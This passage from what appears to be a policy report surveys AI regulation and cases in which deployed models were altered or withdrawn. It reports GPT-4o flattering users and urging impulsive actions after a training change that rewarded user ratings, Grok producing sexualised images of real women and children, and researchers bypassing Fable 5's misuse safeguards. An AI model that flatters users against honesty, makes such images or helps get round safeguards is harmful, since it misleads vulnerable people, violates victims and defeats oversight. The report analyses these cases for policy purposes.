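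New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version linked safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. The change could make more technical failures reportable, but it doesn't help a regulator who is worried about effects on voters or trainees.

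### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference |
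|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Approval before release would do little about effects that appear only after months of public use, unless the regulator could reopen its decision. An evaluator inside a company might be more useful, since they could ask for usage data and compare versions of a model as the company updated it. Much would still depend on whether the law let the regulator treat a model as dangerous because of its effect on society, or only because it could cause something like a cyberattack.

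The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would probably not help the people in either of the main examples. A propagandist who asks a chatbot for a false article and an accountancy firm that buys a bookkeeping assistant both get what they wanted, so the model has done nothing unintended in either case. The rule is a much better fit for an agent that hacks a stranger's computer. The draft Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That could give labour markets more time to adjust, although most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

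The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the bill that deals directly with employment, would make companies report job losses but would not authorise anyone to restrict a model.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover disinformation much more directly. They prohibit false and harmful information, along with content that threatens state power or social stability. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

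Under China's rules, an official can demand a correction without showing that a chatbot changed a vote or measurably shifted public opinion. The drawback is that the same rules let the government suppress accurate criticism by treating it as harmful. They don't make job loss a ground for suspending a service.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, regulate search engines and services where users share content. These services must deal with illegal content, including some foreign interference. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores block access. As passed in 2023, the law covers a chatbot only if it has features such as searching the web or letting users share its output with one another. If a chatbot gave an adult the wrong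 polling date by mistake, that would usually be lawful, so Ofcom could not use these powers in response. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, but the government set it up without legal power to order a developer to change or withdraw one.

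## Cases in which deployed models were changed, restricted or withdrawn

In the best-known cases, developers changed or withdrew models on their own initiative, or governments restricted them using privacy law, powers to block websites, or export controls. Most of these decisions took days or weeks, and the evidence was usually something a model had produced or failed to block rather than a measured effect on society.

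### Galactica and Italy's order against ChatGPT

In November 2022 Meta released a public web demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Scientists soon found that it wrote fluent passages with invented facts and references, and Meta took the demo down after three days. Meta based the decision on examples of bad output rather than an estimate of how many readers the model had misled. Researchers could still download Galactica afterwards, so the withdrawal removed only the easiest way to use it.

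Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI cut off access in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after publishing a fuller explanation of its data use, giving people a way to object to that use, and adding an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Economists later used the ban to study productivity.

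### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.) OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. Casper and colleagues credit outside testers with finding the fault, while OpenAI mentions users' feedback and its own internal signals.

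The fault probably came from a change in training. In this stage, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

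Changing the weights of the training signals can reverse what a model learns, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. Raising their share to four-tenths puts the flattering reply ahead, at 0.72 to 0.68.

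OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users rather than people asking for reassurance. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it, but this was a poor check for flattery because people often like a model that flatters them.

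The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". It said that deception, unreliability and personality problems could block future releases even if other metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release.

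Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o removed the flattery that the update had added, but the restored version was still sycophantic, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima. People involved in the training told the *Journal* that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. This training may therefore have made the model both pleasant to talk to and sycophantic.

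### The first attempt to retire GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as treating it as a friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Many users also objected to having no say in the change, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent taking away a child's plate.

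The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four each on average, and people used the hashtag because they wanted the model back. Lai's figures therefore help explain why these people protested, but not how many ChatGPT users agreed with them. The protest does show that users lose more than working time when a company withdraws a model. Some of the anger was about the lack of warning and choice, so offering both may be an easy way to reduce the harm.

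### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% showed signs of suicidal intent, the share Mengesha and colleagues used in their estimate, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Some people belong to more than one group.

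These are estimates of how many distressed people used ChatGPT, not of how many it harmed. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, and the chatbot may help them, make things worse or do neither. The conversations are so rare that small detection errors can change the totals a lot, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly.

The same publication also compares models, which is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw one. Clinicians graded the replies that GPT-4o and the latest version of GPT-5 gave in difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Moving a vulnerable user from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could therefore plausibly reduce harm, even though the user would still be talking to a chatbot.

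OpenAI's findings warrant some caution because the company was comparing its own products, had chosen conversations likely to produce bad replies, and found that its clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

The case for withdrawing GPT-4o in August was weaker, because the version of GPT-5 that replaced it handled many sensitive conversations badly, and much worse than the October version did. On OpenAI's automated tests, the mid-August version's replies met the company's standards in 27% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the October version. For emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI gave no matching scores for GPT-4o, so these tests don't show whether August's GPT-5 was better or worse than the model it replaced.

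OpenAI had also found a way to restrict GPT-4o without removing it. When a conversation became sensitive, ChatGPT could switch it to a safer model. This protected some users without taking GPT-4o away from everyone else, although its fans worried that such measures would make it unavailable when they most wanted it.

### Why OpenAI finally withdrew it

Altman said in a public question session in late October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

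OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had missed, and retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. The announcement didn't mention harm to users. But people briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that officials had said at internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives.

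Both explanations may be true. But use was low partly because OpenAI had restricted access. By then, only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. A share of 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and those who kept selecting the model were probably more attached to it than the average user. So although low use is a good commercial reason to drop a product, it is weak evidence that the product is doing little harm.

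OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to outside developers through the company's programming interface. A developer could therefore have built a companion chatbot on the model that OpenAI had found hard to make safe. OpenAI may have judged this less risky because most developers use the interface for other purposes, but if safety had been its only reason for retiring the model from ChatGPT, one would expect it to have ended developers' access too.

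Lawsuits make the two kinds of reason harder to separate, because harm to users then costs the company money. Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a California judge consolidated 13 suits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits had helped push OpenAI to act. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, alleged in *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that the company had known from the beginning that the model was particularly dangerous.

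The Human Line Project, a support group, told the *Journal* that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. To show that it was more dangerous, researchers would need the number of cases per million users of each model.

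More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. One user, Brandon Estrella, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Another, a former family therapist, feared that removing it could lead to suicides. Nobody can check these claims, or some of the claims that the model caused deaths, from testimony alone. They are still a reason to give users notice before withdrawing a companion model and to follow up with them afterwards. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in 2026, after almost none in August 2025.

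OpenAI set no conditions for bringing the model back. The litigation continued to grow, and by July lawyers expected the number of suits over self-harm and similar injuries to rise from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). That increase doesn't show that the retirement failed, because people often sue long after an injury.

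### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has its own account on Musk's social network, X. Around the start of 2026, X users were asking it to edit photographs of real women and children to show them naked, in very little clothing or in sexual poses. Governments didn't need a study to establish the harm, because each image had an identifiable victim and anyone could see what the tool had done. PBS reported that when journalists asked about the problem, the company at first replied only "legacy media lies".

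Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, the first time a state had intervened directly against it, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Malaysia followed within a day and the Philippines soon afterwards. The blocks cut off the whole chatbot, even for people who used it for homework or translation, because a government can order internet companies to block a service more easily than it can change one of its features.

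xAI restricted Grok's image tools in two steps. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), it first limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tools and made them easier to identify from their payment details, but anyone willing to pay could still use them. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from creating images of anyone in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places where such images were illegal (Channels TV, 2026).

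The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted that, according to multiple reports, people could still use Grok to undress others in photographs. A regulator that had lifted its block because of the announcement would have acted too early, since the announcement did not prove that the safeguard worked.

The second step came four days after Indonesia's block and on the same day California announced an investigation. The blocks may have hastened it, but the company faced pressure from several governments and a great deal of bad publicity, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

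The governments restored access after the company made promises to each of them. SpaceDaily reported that the company told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornographic content. Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks, once X had promised further preventive measures. Malaysia's regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, and ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that officials promised to monitor the platform closely. Indonesia let Grok resume on 1 February after X had introduced what an official called "layered" measures, which the government would keep checking, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The ministry threatened to suspend Grok again if it found violations.

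These conditions suited the harm fairly well. An official can try to make a prohibited image, see whether Grok refuses, and repeat the test a month later. The threat of a new block also gave the company a reason to keep the safeguard working after the publicity faded. But a national block does little to protect a woman in Jakarta from someone in another country who uses Grok to alter her photograph and posts the result on X, because only a change to the tool itself can prevent that.

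The EU opened an investigation in late January and later changed the law. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, prohibits AI "nudification" apps and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The prohibition applies from 2 December 2026, almost eleven months after Indonesia's block. The ban took much longer than a block, but it applies to a kind of use, whichever company's model is involved, so people in the EU who can no longer make such images with Grok can't lawfully switch to a competing app.

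### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version.

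The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), officials received the information through Amazon's chief executive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, which would require a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

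The order restricted only certain users, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality while they were using the models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, so the company temporarily disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Its other models remained available. A regulator that wants to restrict only some users needs to know whether the developer can identify them.

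#### The government's position

An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Administration officials also said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5.

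If that last claim was right, the government had a strong reason to act quickly, since Mythos 5 was the version Anthropic considered too risky for general release. A short suspension might be worthwhile even if the claim was only fairly likely to be true, because an attacker could do lasting damage in the time it took to settle the question.

#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic disputed both the account of its conduct and the seriousness of the finding. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall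 of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because no developer could make its safeguards impossible to bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, similarly objected that the government had not put comparable controls on those models.

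This argument about marginal risk is a good one if Anthropic described the finding correctly. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same thing with a rival's model, so the order would have prevented almost no harm from the known technique. The argument is less convincing against the fear that the same weakness might expose something worse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a mild interpretation, although it published what it had tested. The government didn't give specific details of its concern in the letter, so outsiders could check less of its case.

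#### How the models came back

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, after what Lutnick called "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, about 19 days after Anthropic disabled it. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

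Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension looks harder to justify, though Anthropic reported the researchers' opinion without publishing their results.

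Lutnick's conditions went beyond fixing the fault. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. The department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such findings, which the two sides had lacked when they disagreed in June. The draft scale considers how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

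The legal basis remained doubtful. Reddie points out that export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, whereas hosted models stay on computers in the United States and users abroad only access them remotely. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of the controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe releases but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

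Some customers became warier even though the models had returned. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, one security specialist said that companies around the world now hesitated to depend on hosted models that could disappear from the market. European politicians called the US power to restrict the models a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. If these customers move to open-weight models, which nobody can recall, the suspension could make later withdrawals less effective.

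The order was based on a weakness in a safeguard and what someone might do with it, not on a measured social impact. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a bypass that had led to a harmful result, and the government's published case was about potential misuse. In the terms of Anderljung and colleagues, this was evidence about capabilities and control, although the burden of the order fell on ordinary users.

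### How the cases compare

| Case | Finding | Who raised it | Time to action | Measure | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Invented facts and references | Scientists | 3 days after release | End of public demonstration | None, but the model stayed downloadable |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy failings, no age check | Data protection authority | 4 months after release | National suspension | About 4 weeks later, with privacy changes and an age check |
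| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattery and bad encouragement | Users, testers and OpenAI | 3 days to first fix | Earlier version | Earlier version stayed, with new tests promised |
| GPT-4o retirement, 2026 | Low use, and harm that was hard to contain | OpenAI, with pressure from lawsuits | 21 months after release | Withdrawal from ChatGPT only | No conditions |
| Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Public and governments | Days to weeks | National blocks and limits on images | 2 to 3 weeks after the blocks, with promised safeguards |
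| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A way round safeguards | Amazon researchers | 3 days after release | Order against foreign users, then temporary recall | Fable 5 after 19 days, with a new filter and commitments |

None of these decisions was based on a measurement of disinformation or job loss. Galactica is the closest case to disinformation, but its false statements were mistakes, and Meta acted on examples of them rather than a measurement. The retirement of GPT-4o is the closest to a decision about an effect on society, because OpenAI had data on distressed users and had compared the model with its replacement. However, OpenAI publicly gave low use as the reason.

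How quickly a developer responded depended at least as much on what it could do as on how serious the harm was. OpenAI reversed the April update within days because it had the previous version ready and few people had grown attached to the new one. OpenAI took much longer to remove GPT-4o itself, even though it was linked to far more serious allegations, because many users relied on it and the first replacement was unsatisfactory.

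Most of the conditions for returning a model to service were also easy to check. Italian officials could read a privacy notice, Indonesian officials could ask Grok for a prohibited image, and American researchers could repeat the Amazon test. A regulator that suspended a bookkeeping assistant because accountancy firms were hiring fewer trainees would have no comparable test. It could make the assistant's return conditional on a recovery in hiring, but hiring would depend on the firms, the economy and rival products, so the developer might never meet the condition however much it changed its model.
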